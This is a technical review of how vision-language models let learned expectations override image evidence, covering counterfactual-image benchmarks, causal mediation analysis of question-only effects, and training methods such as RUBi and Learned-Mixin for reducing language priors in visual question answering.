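Other test sets of this kind have proved harder. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) introduced ViLP, which has 300 questions, each with one picture that fits the expected answer and two that contradict it. In one of the benchmark's two settings, GPT-4o without pictures scored 92.33% where the expected answer was right and zero where it was wrong, so the questions trigger the intended prior. With the pictures, it answered 66.17% of the contradicting cases correctly, compared with 98.33% for people. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 70.3% on ViLP in tests by Lan and colleagues.

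Models did worst at counting. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) added a leg to birds and mammals in pictures, and five models counted the legs correctly 2.12% of the time. The paper reports an average counting accuracy of 17.05% across seven kinds of subject, including logos, chess boards and optical illusions. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 60.3% on this benchmark, though the benchmark includes yes/no questions as well as counting.

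Lan and colleagues also built a harder set, SABRE-Prior, on which six leading models of mid-2026 averaged 17.8 to 31.3%. These figures need careful interpretation, because the researchers kept only the questions that Gemini 3.5 Flash had answered incorrectly, which guarantees it a low score and probably lowers the others. They also allowed most models at most 16 tokens per answer, which left no room for reasoning. In two of the four parts, a model gets credit for a case only if it answers all four yes/no questions about it correctly, which random guessing would achieve 6% of the time. Another part contains questions about things the picture doesn't show, such as the contents of a closed box, and the correct answer is "unknown". In the part closest to the bananas, models have to count things such as the legs of a five-legged chair, and their accuracy ranged from 14 to 26%.

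Physically odd pictures may confuse a model, so Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, collected 4,500 pictures of rare but possible scenes, using real photographs where they could find them. They also measured each model's expectations separately instead of assuming that all models share them, because the models they compared agreed on fewer than 80% of the answers they gave blind, or without the image. Each model first answers the multiple-choice questions blind. The researchers discard the questions it gets right and count how often it repeats its blind answer to the rest when shown the image. A model that misses 99 questions blind and repeats 26 of those answers with the image has a prior adherence rate of 26/99, or about 26%.

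OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a rate of 26.0%, Gemini 3 Flash 28.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 30.4%. The 21 open models ranged from 30.0 to 72.1%. Within model families, the rate mostly fell as size increased, although Ma and colleagues conclude that larger models are no better at resisting their priors. In the InternVL3.5 family, for example, it fell steadily from 51.5% with 2 billion parameters to 30.0% with 38 billion. The only increase within a family was negligible, from 36.80 to 36.95% between the two largest InternVL3 models.

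### Failing to see and overriding what was seen

Suppose a picture shows a drone with eight propellers and a model answers "four". In *VTK-Bench*, Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) list three possible causes. The model may be unable to count the propellers, may have been influenced by a misleading description in the question, or may have registered all eight and still favored the number it associates with drones. They wrote 300 items in which the picture, the accompanying text and common knowledge each support a different answer. Most of the 11 open models they tested gave the common-knowledge answer more often than the one from the misleading text. Larger models were much better at resisting the text, but their resistance to the prior improved less.

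Giving each source a different answer separates the influence of the text from that of the prior, but it cannot by itself show whether the model misread the image or the prior overrode what it saw. A model that fails to count the propellers must still answer, and its best guess is "four". The two problems need different remedies, because subtracting the prior can help only if the model's scores still contain some evidence for "eight".

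This ambiguity affects many of the most striking results. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 counted correctly in 93.2% of ordinary pictures but only 15.1% of edited ones, and it gave the usual count in 84.5% of the edited cases. The high score on ordinary pictures does not prove that GPT-5 can count the objects, because the usual count is the correct answer for those pictures. When GPT-5.5 answered questions from Ma and colleagues incorrectly, it repeated its blind answer about 87% of the time, which could mean that it missed the unusual detail or that it overruled it.

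Asking further questions about the same picture gives a better indication. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, gave models a picture and a caption with a missing word, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach." The wording suggests "volleyball", but in the picture the women are playing soccer and some men are playing volleyball. Before looking at the final completion, the researchers put yes/no questions to the model in three stages:

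- Is soccer being played in the picture?
- Are the women playing soccer, and are the men playing volleyball?
- Are the women playing volleyball, and are the men playing soccer?

The correct answers are "yes" in the first two stages and "no" in the last. Among cases where the model's text-only completion was wrong, the researchers compared those where it kept the wrong word after receiving the picture with those where it corrected itself. Averaged over four small open models, accuracy was lower in the uncorrected cases by 9.8 points for recognising the object, 10.7 for the relationships, and 33.7 for rejecting the misleading alternative. Gemma 3 4B recognised the object in 92.9% of the uncorrected cases but rejected the alternative in only 16.1%.

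So the models often recognise the right object but fail to rule out the wrong one. However, part of the large gap in the last stage comes from the comparison itself, because a model that has completed the caption with "volleyball" is likely to say "yes" when asked whether the women are playing volleyball. A general tendency to answer "yes" would also help in the first two stages and hurt in the last, where accuracy was only 53 to 61% even in the corrected cases.

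In the same experiments, models chose the right word in 90 to 98% of cases when they had answered all the yes/no questions correctly. An extremely strong prior lowered this figure by 2 to 8 points, depending on the model. Pure overriding, in which a model gets every detail right and still gives the expected answer, was therefore uncommon in these tests, which limits how much the final decision can be to blame. Fang and colleagues add that such errors are harder to find in stronger models when the conflict is simple.

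### How clarity and expectation combine

Vankadaru and DuTell approached the problem by changing the pictures gradually. One of their examples shows a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, where a model expects a parrot. They kept only the cases in which a model chose the expected answer without the image. With undamaged images, their eleven open models chose the image's answer in 64 to 82% of these cases. The researchers then blurred the images or added noise, and described the results with the equation

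ln[p/(1 − p)] = a ln τ − bπ + c

where p is the probability that the model follows the image and τ is the clarity of the image, which equals 1 when it is undamaged. The strength of the prior, π, is the model's text-only preference for the expected answer, measured relative to the average. The weights a and b show how much each matters.

For the model LLaVA-1.5, a is 0.31 and b is 0.22, and it followed the undamaged image 73% of the time. If 73% is the rate for an average prior, the equation predicts 57% when blur reduces clarity to a tenth, 64% when the prior is two logits stronger, and 47% when both change. A given change in clarity or prior strength shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the level of the other. In the seven models tested with blur applied at the image size the model processes, the strongest blur reduced the share of answers that followed the image by 20 to 48 percentage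 points, whether the prior was weak or strong. These average tendencies explain little about any single answer.

The object that contradicts the prior matters most in the image. Blurring only that object reduced the models' preference for the image's answer by 0.59 to 1.91 logits, while turning an equally large area elsewhere gray changed it by at most 0.13. Vankadaru and DuTell also tried the reverse, heavily blurring the whole image and then restoring only the contradicting object. This raised the share of answers that followed the image by 10 to 35 percentage points in all nine models tested, while restoring an equally large area elsewhere made little difference.

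Sharpening the object or increasing its contrast brought no reliable gain in any of nine models, and cropping the image to the object lowered the share in eight. If some of the errors on clean images came from missing the object, one might expect these edits to help. Their failure suggests that the object was already clear enough and that the prior overrode what the models saw. It does not prove that the models had recognised the object, however, because cropping also removes the surroundings and sharpening adds no detail that the original lacked.

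Measurements inside the network support a similar reading. The researchers ran a model on the original image, then replaced its activity in a few layers with activity from a grayscale copy. If this weakened the model's preference for the answer shown in the image as much as the grayscale image did, the relevant evidence must have passed through those layers. They found this evidence at the image token positions in the early layers. Between 53 and 74% of the way through the network, depending on the model, it moved to the position from which the model produces its answer.

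A few attention heads, the components that move information between positions, carry the evidence into the answer. In seven of the eight architectures, disabling 20 of them reversed 4 to 25% of the decisions that had followed the image. Tripling their influence corrected only 12 to 33% of the decisions that had followed the prior, and on a second dataset it worked better than amplifying random heads in only five of nine models. The same pathway operates when the image agrees with the prior, so there seems to be no separate mechanism for conflicts that a correction could turn off.

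Vankadaru and DuTell repeated the behavioral tests on three frontier models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Clearer images again made the models more likely to follow the image. The models still gave the answer that matched the image in 83 to 91% of cases when shown only the object that contradicted the prior, and in 30 to 51% when shown a random crop of the same size.

### When the image matters during a longer answer

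These experiments concern a single decision, but a current model may write several sentences before it commits to an answer. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) examined how long a model needs the image while it writes. They blocked the model's attention to the image tokens from a chosen point onwards, kept everything it had already computed, and measured the loss of accuracy. Most of the tests used Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

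Blocking the image after the model had processed a counting question made no measurable difference when the model had to answer immediately, but lowered accuracy when it reasoned step by step. The loss was smaller when blocking began later in the answer. On simple computer-generated scenes, blocking from the 32nd token lowered accuracy about two-thirds as much as blocking from the first, and blocking from the 64th reduced it only a little. On real photographs, blocking from the 32nd token no longer lowered accuracy.

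What the model had written mattered more than the number of tokens. In one task, it first stated which quarter of a scene contained a yellow star, then had to count the green objects in that quarter. Blocking the image before the model had named the colors of those objects reduced accuracy, but blocking it after the model had written enough to determine the count had no visible effect. Osaka and colleagues also replaced the stored image information with that of a scene containing a different number of green objects. The model's answers shifted towards the new number only if it had not yet written down the colors.

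The written words are only part of the explanation, because the model evidently also retains visual information that it has not put into words. The researchers gave the model the same 64 opening tokens with and without access to the image while it processed the question, then blocked the image for the rest of the answer. When those tokens came from the normal condition, the block lowered the score by 6 points with the earlier access and by 14 points without it.

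Osaka and colleagues did not test images that contradict a strong prior, so their results do not measure whether a prior overrides the image. They do suggest that a prior can most easily affect the answer when the model first writes down the relevant detail. Until then, the model still depends on the image, but once it has written "yellow" for a green banana, the rest of the answer may follow that word. However, the experiments comparing the stages before and after the model wrote the colors used only artificial scenes and one model, and the researchers cannot say whether writing the colors down caused the change or merely accompanied it.

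### Errors on easy questions

Tests whose answers contradict the prior show what a model does when its expectation is wrong, but not how often that happens in ordinary use. For comparison, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions, 316 of them with images, that are easy for people but had each caused at least one earlier model to fail. The five best of 18 current models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

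The researchers also arranged the questions in groups of four close variants and calculated how often a model would answer all four correctly in four consecutive tries. The top five models averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best, scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on this stricter measure. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have gotten all 16 answers right only 70% of the time. The higher score means that it mostly misses the same few questions repeatedly.

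A language model classified the wrong answers of all 18 models. It attributed 73% to errors in visual perception, mainly misjudged positions or directions (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). It attributed only 8% to answering the familiar version of a question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle with a changed condition. More than half of the counting errors were near misses, such as being off by one. A second language model attributed almost the same share, 72%, to perception.

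These percentages do not establish how strong priors are. In most of the questions, the image does not contradict an expectation, so a prior has little opportunity to override the visual evidence. The labels come from reading the answers, so an error caused by a prior may be labeled as a miscount. The top five models made fewer than a tenth of the errors, so the percentages mostly describe the weaker models. Still, the predominance of near misses fits poor vision better than a fixed expectation, which would tend to produce the usual number rather than one close to the correct count.

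*HumanSightBench* (2026) also suggests that vision remains a weakness. Before GPT-6 Astra was added to its results, all eight models failed the same 16.0% of its 2,876 items in each of three runs. Among counting items, the share was 61.8%.

Longer reasoning does not make up for this. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score on the stricter measure fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3.1 points on visual questions.

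## Drawing the causal graph and defining the effects

Niu and colleagues used causal mediation analysis to define the language prior that they subtract. This branch of statistics divides the effect of one variable on another among the causal paths between them.

### Graphs and mediators

A causal graph represents variables as points and joins them with arrows. An arrow from X to Y means that X affects Y directly, not through any other variable in the graph. If X also affects M, and M affects Y, then M is a *mediator* and X has an indirect effect on Y through it.

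*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) defines both kinds of effect in a way that works for nonlinear systems. One of its examples is a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The drug therefore affects recovery both directly and through the mediator, aspirin.

Isolating the drug's direct effect requires holding the aspirin dose fixed. For the *controlled* direct effect, every patient gets the same dose, while for the *natural* direct effect, each patient gets the dose they would have taken without the drug. The two effects can differ greatly. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. This patient's natural direct effect is zero, because the dose without the drug is zero, but the controlled direct effect at a higher dose is not.

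Indirect effects are harder to define because holding a variable fixed cannot remove the direct effect. Pearl's solution combines two situations that cannot occur together. The patient doesn't get the drug, but takes as much aspirin as he or she would have taken if given the drug. Any change in recovery must then come from the aspirin.

To write such combinations, let x stand for receiving the treatment and x* for not receiving it, and let M(x) and M(x*) be the mediator's values in each case. Y(x, M(x*)) is the outcome for a patient who gets the drug but takes the aspirin dose they would have taken without it. A shorter form is Y(1,0), where the first number shows whether the treatment acts directly and the second whether the mediator responds to it.

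### Four scores and five effects

Suppose that one patient's recovery, on some scale, would be as follows:

- Y(0,0) = 0 without the drug
- Y(1,0) = 3 with the drug but the aspirin dose of an untreated patient
- Y(0,1) = 1 without the drug but with the aspirin dose of a treated patient
- Y(1,1) = 6 with the drug and the aspirin dose that follows from it

Five comparisons between these scores have names:

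| Effect | Comparison | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect (TE) | Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) | 6 |
| Natural direct effect (NDE) | Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | 3 |
| Total indirect effect (TIE) | Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) | 3 |
| Natural indirect effect (NIE) | Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) | 1 |
| Total direct effect (TDE) | Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) | 5 |

The total effect splits in two ways: NDE plus TIE is 3 + 3, and TDE plus NIE is 5 + 1. But NDE plus NIE is only 4. The missing 2 points are the interaction between the paths, the extra recovery that occurs only when the patient has both the drug and the additional aspirin:

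Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0) = 6 − 3 − 1 + 0 = 2

TIE and NIE both measure the drug's effect through aspirin, but only TIE includes the interaction, because TIE is measured with the drug present and NIE with it absent. If Y(1,1) were 4, there would be no interaction and both would equal 1. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2026) calls effects without the interaction "pure" and those with it "total".

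Pearl expressed the same relationship by reversing the change. If the patient keeps taking the drug but goes back to the untreated aspirin dose, recovery falls from 6 to 3, a reverse indirect effect of −3. The total effect is the natural direct effect minus this reverse indirect effect, or 3 − (−3) = 6. In a linear system, the reverse indirect effect is the negative of the forward one, so the natural direct and indirect effects add up to the total.

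### The graph for visual question answering

The graph of Niu and colleagues has four variables: the question Q, the image V, the answer A, and the mediator K, which is the joint representation of question and image. Three paths lead to the answer:

| Path | What it contributes | Example with the green bananas |
|---|---|---|
| Q → A | Answers suggested by the question alone | The word "bananas" favors "yellow" |
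| V → A | Answers suggested by the image alone | A picture of fruit favors "banana" |
| Q and V → K → A | Answers that depend on both | The color of the fruit in question favors "green" |

The treatment here is supplying the question q and the image v. An asterisk marks the no-treatment value, so q* and v* stand for a missing question and a missing image. The mediator is k when the model has both inputs and k* when it has neither. Z(q, v, k) is the score of one candidate answer under the stated conditions, and the effects are

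TE = Z(q, v, k) − Z(q*, v*, k*)

NDE = Z(q, v*, k*) − Z(q*, v*, k*)

TIE = TE − NDE = Z(q, v, k) − Z(q, v*, k*)

Z(q, v, k) is the ordinary score, computed from the question, the image and their combination. Z(q, v*, k*) is the score the model would give if it had the question but no image and had combined nothing. The question is then present on its direct path but absent from the mediator, like the drug in Y(1,0). Z(q*, v*, k*) is the score the model would give with no input at all, and it cancels out of the TIE.

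Some invented scores show how the subtraction can change the answer:

| Quantity | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Z(q, v, k) | 5 | 4 |
| Z(q, v*, k*) | 3 | 1 |
| Z(q*, v*, k*) | 0 | 0 |
| TE | 5 | 4 |
| NDE | 3 | 1 |
| TIE | 2 | 3 |

The ordinary score and the total effect both favor "yellow". The TIE favors "green", because more of that answer's score depends on the image.

The same subtraction can damage a correct answer when the image and the prior agree. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that counterfactual comparisons tend to miss a cause when another cause would have been enough by itself. Suppose the bananas are yellow, and the formula that combines the paths caps each answer's score at 5. If the question alone brings "yellow" to 5, adding the image changes nothing and the TIE is zero. The image might also raise "brown" from 1 to 2, and "brown" would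 then win with a TIE of 1. Niu and colleagues' formulas do have an upper limit, so this can happen in principle, though how often depends on the scores the network learns.

### Keeping the question as context

Niu and colleagues chose TIE over NIE to keep the useful part of the question's contribution, such as restricting the answers to colors. Earlier methods such as RUBi drop the question-only branch when answering, which amounts to using the NIE. In *Introspective Distillation for Robust Question Answering*, Niu and Zhang (2021) accept either effect as a way to approximate a model for test data with different answer frequencies.

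TIE keeps the question in both of its terms, but the useful context can still be lost. If the path scores add up, the question's direct contribution cancels, and TIE equals NIE when the rest of the comparison is the same. Suppose the direct path gives "yellow" 3 points, "green" 1 point and "yes" −4 points. The subtraction removes the advantage of "yellow" over "green", but also that of "green" over "yes". The model then has to rely on K to restrict the answers to colors.

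TIE can retain more of the question's influence when the paths interact. For example, if the combining formula multiplies the scores, the question can still make color answers more sensitive to evidence from the image, but it may also make "yellow" more sensitive than "green". The interaction can therefore contain both useful context and harmful bias, and TIE does not separate them.

### Why a network is easier to analyze than a patient

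The mixed situations cannot be observed in people. Pearl notes that the only way to find out how much aspirin an untreated patient would take if given the drug is to give the patient the drug, after which the patient is no longer untreated. Researchers therefore estimate average effects by comparing different people, which requires strong assumptions.

Nabi and Benkeser list a sufficient set of four assumptions. First, the recorded values must match what would have happened if someone had set the treatment and mediator to those levels. Second, every level of the treatment and mediator must be possible for every kind of person. Third, after adjustment for the measured background variables, no hidden factor may distort the relationships between treatment, mediator and outcome. The fourth assumption, cross-world independence, concerns two situations that cannot both happen. Among people with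 the same background, the outcome with the drug and a given dose of aspirin must be unrelated to the dose the person would have taken without the drug.

Under these assumptions, the average for a mixed situation is

E[Y(a, M(a′))] = Σ E[Y | a, m, b] P(m | a′, b) P(b)

where a is the treatment that acts directly, a′ the treatment that determines the mediator, m a level of the mediator and b a combination of background variables. The sum runs over all values of m and b. Every quantity on the right can come from ordinary data.

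The fourth assumption is the most disputed. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) explains that researchers can neither ensure it by randomizing treatments nor disprove it with data. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, give a practical example in which it fails even though the treatment affects no common cause of the mediator and the outcome. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) notes that without this assumption, the data do not determine the natural effects unless researchers restrict the model in some other way. Researchers can still calculate a range of possible values for the effects, but Nabi and Benkeser warn that the range may be wide.

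This problem does not arise for a neural network, because researchers can run it repeatedly on the same input and set its internal values themselves. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) treats the network's computation graph as its causal graph. Intervening means replacing one internal value and recalculating everything that depends on it. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes a network's components as mediators between input and output. For the VQA graph, a researcher can give the question to the direct path, set K to its no-treatment value and read off Z(q, v*, k*) for a single photograph, without assuming independence across worlds.

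A network has no natural state that corresponds to having no input, so the method also needs a stand-in for a missing input. Niu and colleagues use a learned constant that is the same for every answer, so that a missing input favors none of them. A different stand-in would give a different direct effect, though the calculation would be just as exact.

The exactness also applies only to the network the designers built. In the early classifier described at the start, which multiplied the image vector by the question vector, every influence of the question passes through the product. There is no Q → A path, so the question's natural direct effect is zero, however strongly the model is biased toward answering "yellow" to questions about the color of bananas. Niu and colleagues created the direct path by adding a question-only branch. The effect along this path equals the language prior only to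 the extent that training has put the prior in that branch.

*Interpretational errors in statistical causal inference* (Sarvet, Stensrud and Wen, 2023) describes a related mistake in medical statistics. The formula for the natural direct effect can represent at least four different causal quantities, which are equal only under strong assumptions, and researchers often estimate one but interpret it as another. Interpreting the effect of the question-only branch as "the language prior" risks a similar mistake.

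### The image's own direct effect

The quantity that Niu and colleagues call TIE also contains more than an indirect effect. Their total effect compares supplying both the question and the image with supplying neither, but the direct effect they subtract belongs to the question alone. The image's direct effect therefore remains, as becomes clear when the TIE is split in two:

TIE = [Z(q, v, k) − Z(q, v, k*)] + [Z(q, v, k*) − Z(q, v*, k*)]

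The first bracket is the contribution through K. The second is the contribution of V → A, which does not require the model to relate the image to the question.

In *Unveiling Cross Modality Bias in Visual Question Answering*, Vosoughi, Deng and colleagues (2023) report that Niu and colleagues' model answered "cat" with high confidence when asked "Is she eating?" about a picture of a woman and a cat. Vosoughi and colleagues attribute the error to a bias towards prominent objects. This explanation is consistent with a surviving V → A effect, but the joint representation could have produced the same answer.

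One option is to leave out the V → A path. The TIE is then Z(q, k) − Z(q, k*), and everything the image contributes has to pass through K. Niu and colleagues tested both graphs with three base networks and two combining formulas. Leaving out the path made little difference to accuracy on VQA-CP v2, changing it by between −0.5 and +1.4 points. However, a network with no separate image path can still learn, inside K, a bias toward prominent objects.

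Vosoughi and colleagues instead proposed a larger graph, called Possible Worlds VQA. It separates the correct answer from the model's predicted answer and treats the correct answer as a cause of both the question and the image. It also adds an unobserved confounder, a hidden common cause, for the question writer's experience and preferences. This confounder influences the question and the correct answer, and it influences the image through the correct answer.

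Their proposed subtraction keeps the real question and the real image in the second term and replaces only the mediator:

TIE = Z(q, v, k) − Z(q, v, k*)

This is the first of the two brackets above, and it is the standard total indirect effect when question and image together count as the treatment. The three graphs lead to the following results:

| Graph | Subtracted term | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
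| Niu and colleagues | Z(q, v*, k*) | Q → A | V → A and K → A |
| Without V → A | Z(q, k*) | Q → A | K → A |
| Possible Worlds VQA | Z(q, v, k*) | Q → A and V → A | K → A |

Vosoughi and colleagues' graph gives reason to doubt their claim that the subtraction also removes the influence of the confounder. Every route they list from the confounder to the predicted answer passes through K, and the formula keeps K's contribution. Part of the graph also describes how people created the dataset, which setting values inside a trained network cannot change.

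The paper's equation for producing answers replaces the image as well as the mediator, so it is the same subtraction that Niu and colleagues use. If the experiments followed that equation, they did not remove the image's direct effect. The method scored much higher on number questions, but much of the gain came from a new combining formula. With one base network, that formula alone raised accuracy on these questions from 12.4% to 37.6%, and the full method raised it to 57.7%.

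### A prior that passes through the mediator

All three subtractions keep the contribution of K, and K depends on the question. A network can therefore learn "bananas are yellow" in the joint representation as easily as in the question-only branch. In the table below, two invented networks give the same ordinary scores for the photograph of green bananas. Each ordinary score is the sum of the path scores, and every no-treatment score is zero.

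| Contribution | Network 1: yellow | Network 1: green | Network 2: yellow | Network 2: green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q → A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| V → A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| K → A | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Ordinary score | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| TIE | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Network 2 differs from network 1 only in that two points of its preference for "yellow" are in K instead of the question-only branch. The subtraction corrects network 1, but network 2 still answers "yellow". Both networks have the same graph, so we can't tell from the graph which one training will produce.

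The prior in K remains after the subtraction because k* does not respond to the question. One could instead withhold only the image and let the rest of the network process the question as usual. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Scaling Test-Time Robustness of Vision-Language Models via Self-Critical Inference Framework*, computing Z(q, v) − Z(q, v*), because current vision-language models have no explicit joint feature to replace. They equate this difference with the TIE, but it measures the total effect of the image with the question held fixed. If the prior adds the same amount to a score with and without the image, it cancels wherever in the network it arises.

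Neither kind of subtraction removes an expectation that depends on the image. One example is the expectation of a usual count, which Alzahrani and colleagues traced mainly to the model recognizing the animal in the picture.

Shortcuts that combine the question with the image are common in the VQA data. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) listed the question words, detected objects and answer for each training example in VQA v2, then searched for simple rules that predict the answer. They kept rules that applied to about eight or more examples and were right at least 30% of the time. Of roughly 1.12 million rules, about 50,000 used only words, 77,000 used only objects, and the remaining 90% or so used both.

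One rule predicts "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. It was right for 98% of the 667 training examples it matched. It fails for "What sport field is in the background?" when someone in the picture is holding a racket but the field is for soccer. A question-only branch cannot represent this rule because it has no information about the racket.

Many of the rules overlap, so their number does not measure how often models use them. But when Dancette and colleagues tested models on examples for which the rules give the wrong answer, accuracy was much lower, and most existing methods for reducing bias did not significantly improve it.

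## Training a question-only branch to absorb the prior

The subtraction works only if training puts the prior in the question-only branch. Three earlier methods trained a question-only predictor alongside the main model. They differ mainly in how this predictor changes the gradient, the error signal used to adjust the main model's weights.

### Penalizing question vectors that reveal the answer

Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, attached a small two-layer network to the question encoder, the part of a classifier that turns the question into a vector. They trained this network to predict the answer from the vector alone. If the small network succeeds, the question vector contains enough information to guess without the image. The method therefore reverses the sign of the small network's gradient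 before passing it back to the encoder. The small network keeps improving at guessing, while the encoder changes to make guessing harder. The encoder minimizes

L_main − λ L_question

where L_main is the main model's loss, L_question the small network's loss, and λ the strength of the penalty.

If λ is too large, the encoder discards even the question type, and the model no longer learns that "What color" calls for a color. To make the penalty less destructive, Ramakrishnan and his co-authors added an entropy-based term that rewards the encoder when the small network's prediction is uncertain but the full model's prediction, which also uses the image, is confident. Only the encoder receives the gradient from this term, because the rest of the main model could otherwise satisfy it just by becoming overconfident.

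The researchers tested the method on UpDn, a widely used classifier that detects regions in the image and weights them according to the question. UpDn alone scored 39.74% on VQA-CP v2. The reversed gradient raised this to 40.08%, and both terms together raised it to 41.17%. The overall gain was small because accuracy rose from 42.27% to 65.49% on yes/no questions but fell from 46.05% to 35.48% on "other" questions.

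In *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, Grand and Belinkov (2019) found a similar trade-off on VQA-CP v1. With the reversed gradient, accuracy rose from 16.75% to 93.41% on questions beginning "is there a", but fell from 47.71% to 21.36% on those beginning "what color is the". Their model answered "beach" when asked which animal a picture showed. Training was also unstable. On VQA-CP v2, the method helped only when they introduced the penalty gradually, after the first 2,000 training steps. This raised accuracy from 38.80% to 42.33%, but in-domain accuracy on held-out questions still fell from 67.76% to 56.90%.

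### Masking the main model's scores

RUBi, the method of Cadene and colleagues, changes the loss instead of making the question vector less informative. Its question-only branch produces a score for each answer, and the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts each score to a number between 0 and 1. These numbers form a mask that multiplies the main model's logits during training:

masked logit = z_k × σ(z_q)

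where z_k is the main model's logit for an answer and z_q the branch's score for it. The softmax and the cross-entropy loss then use the masked logits.

Suppose the branch has learned that bananas are usually yellow, so its mask is 0.9 for "yellow" and 0.2 for the other colors. The main model gives the correct answer a logit of 3 for both a photograph of yellow bananas and one of green bananas.

| Answer | Mask | Yellow bananas: logit | Yellow bananas: masked | Green bananas: logit | Green bananas: masked |
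|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| green | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| brown | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Loss | | 0.408 | 0.167 | 0.408 | 1.608 |

Ordinary training would give the photographs of yellow and green bananas the same loss. The mask lowers the loss on the yellow bananas, because the question-only branch already favors the right answer, and raises it on the green ones, because the branch favors the wrong answer. The main model then learns less from examples that can be answered from the question alone and more from those where the branch's answer is wrong.

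The mask also scales the gradient that reaches each logit. For the yellow bananas, the upward push on "yellow" falls from 0.335 to 0.139. For the green ones, the downward push on "yellow" grows from 0.245 to 0.599. The upward push on "green" shrinks from 0.335 to 0.160, because the mask for "green" is only 0.2. In this example, the higher loss mostly trains the model to lower the logit of the usual answer rather than to recognize green. The mask works as intended only on positive logits, because it moves a negative logit closer to zero, which raises that answer's score.

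The masked loss trains the main model and the branch together. A separate question-only loss trains the branch to predict the answer by itself, but RUBi stops this loss's gradient before the question encoder, which the branch shares with the main model. Otherwise, the gradient would make the question vector better at predicting answers without the image. Ramakrishnan and his co-authors instead reverse the corresponding gradient. The question-only loss matters most on UpDn, where RUBi scored 44.23% with it and 39.47% without it, slightly below UpDn alone.

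Cadene and colleagues ran most of their experiments on S-MRL, a simplified version of an earlier classifier called MuRel. RUBi raised S-MRL's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 38.46% to 47.11%. They also trained S-MRL without the question-only branch, but sampled the questions so that every answer was equally common within each question type. This raised accuracy to 42.11%, a gain about two-fifths as large as RUBi's.

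### Adding weighted log-probabilities

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, train the second predictor first, then freeze it while they train the main model. This bias model receives only the question type, such as "What color are the". It can learn that "white" is a common answer after those words, but not that bananas are usually yellow, so it cannot absorb that link if the main model learns it.

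Their simplest method multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales the results to add up to one. On VQA-CP v2, this raised accuracy only from 39.18% to 39.93%. An experiment on a text task with an artificial bias showed one way the method can fail. When the main model could detect that the bias was unreliable, it learned to cancel the bias model's contribution. Used alone, the main model then gave the answer suggested by the bias an average probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would have given it 33%.

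Learned-Mixin avoids this by letting the main model decide how much weight the bias model gets on each example:

combined probability = softmax(log p + g log b)

where p is the main model's probability for an answer, b is the bias model's, and g is the weight. The network calculates g from its last hidden layer with a function that is never negative, so it cannot reverse the bias. For VQA, Clark and colleagues apply the same idea to each answer separately, because UpDn treats every possible answer as its own yes-or-no decision.

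Suppose the question begins "What color are the", and the bias model gives "white" a probability of 0.8 and "yellow" and "green" 0.1 each. The main model is still untrained and gives every answer the same probability. The table shows how strongly training raises the main model's logit for the correct answer.

| Weight g | Push if "white" is correct | Push if "green" is correct | Entropy of the weighted bias |
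|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1.099 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.900 | 0.639 |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.985 | 0.157 |

With a larger weight, the main model learns less from the typical answer and slightly more from the exception. Unlike RUBi's mask, the added term does not scale down the gradient on "green". But training can drive g to zero, which removes the correction and lets the main model learn the prior itself. The +H version therefore adds a penalty proportional to the entropy in the last column. A larger g lowers this entropy by making the weighted bias less even, so the penalty pushes g upward.

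In a training example showing a white door, g was 0.87 without the penalty and 4.32 with it. In another, showing a purple tennis court, "white" was the wrong answer, yet g still rose from 0.11 without the penalty to 2.34 with it. The penalty increased the bias model's influence even where the main model had given it almost no weight.

Niu and colleagues list the following accuracies for the three methods. The VQA v2 figures come from copies of the models retrained on that dataset.

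| Method | Base model | VQA-CP v2: base | VQA-CP v2: with method | VQA v2: base | VQA v2: with method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial regularization | UpDn | 39.74 | 41.17 | 63.48 | 62.75 |
| RUBi | S-MRL | 38.46 | 47.11 | 63.10 | 61.16 |
| Learned-Mixin | UpDn | 39.74 | 48.78 | 63.48 | 63.26 |
| Learned-Mixin +H | UpDn | 39.74 | 52.01 | 63.48 | 56.35 |

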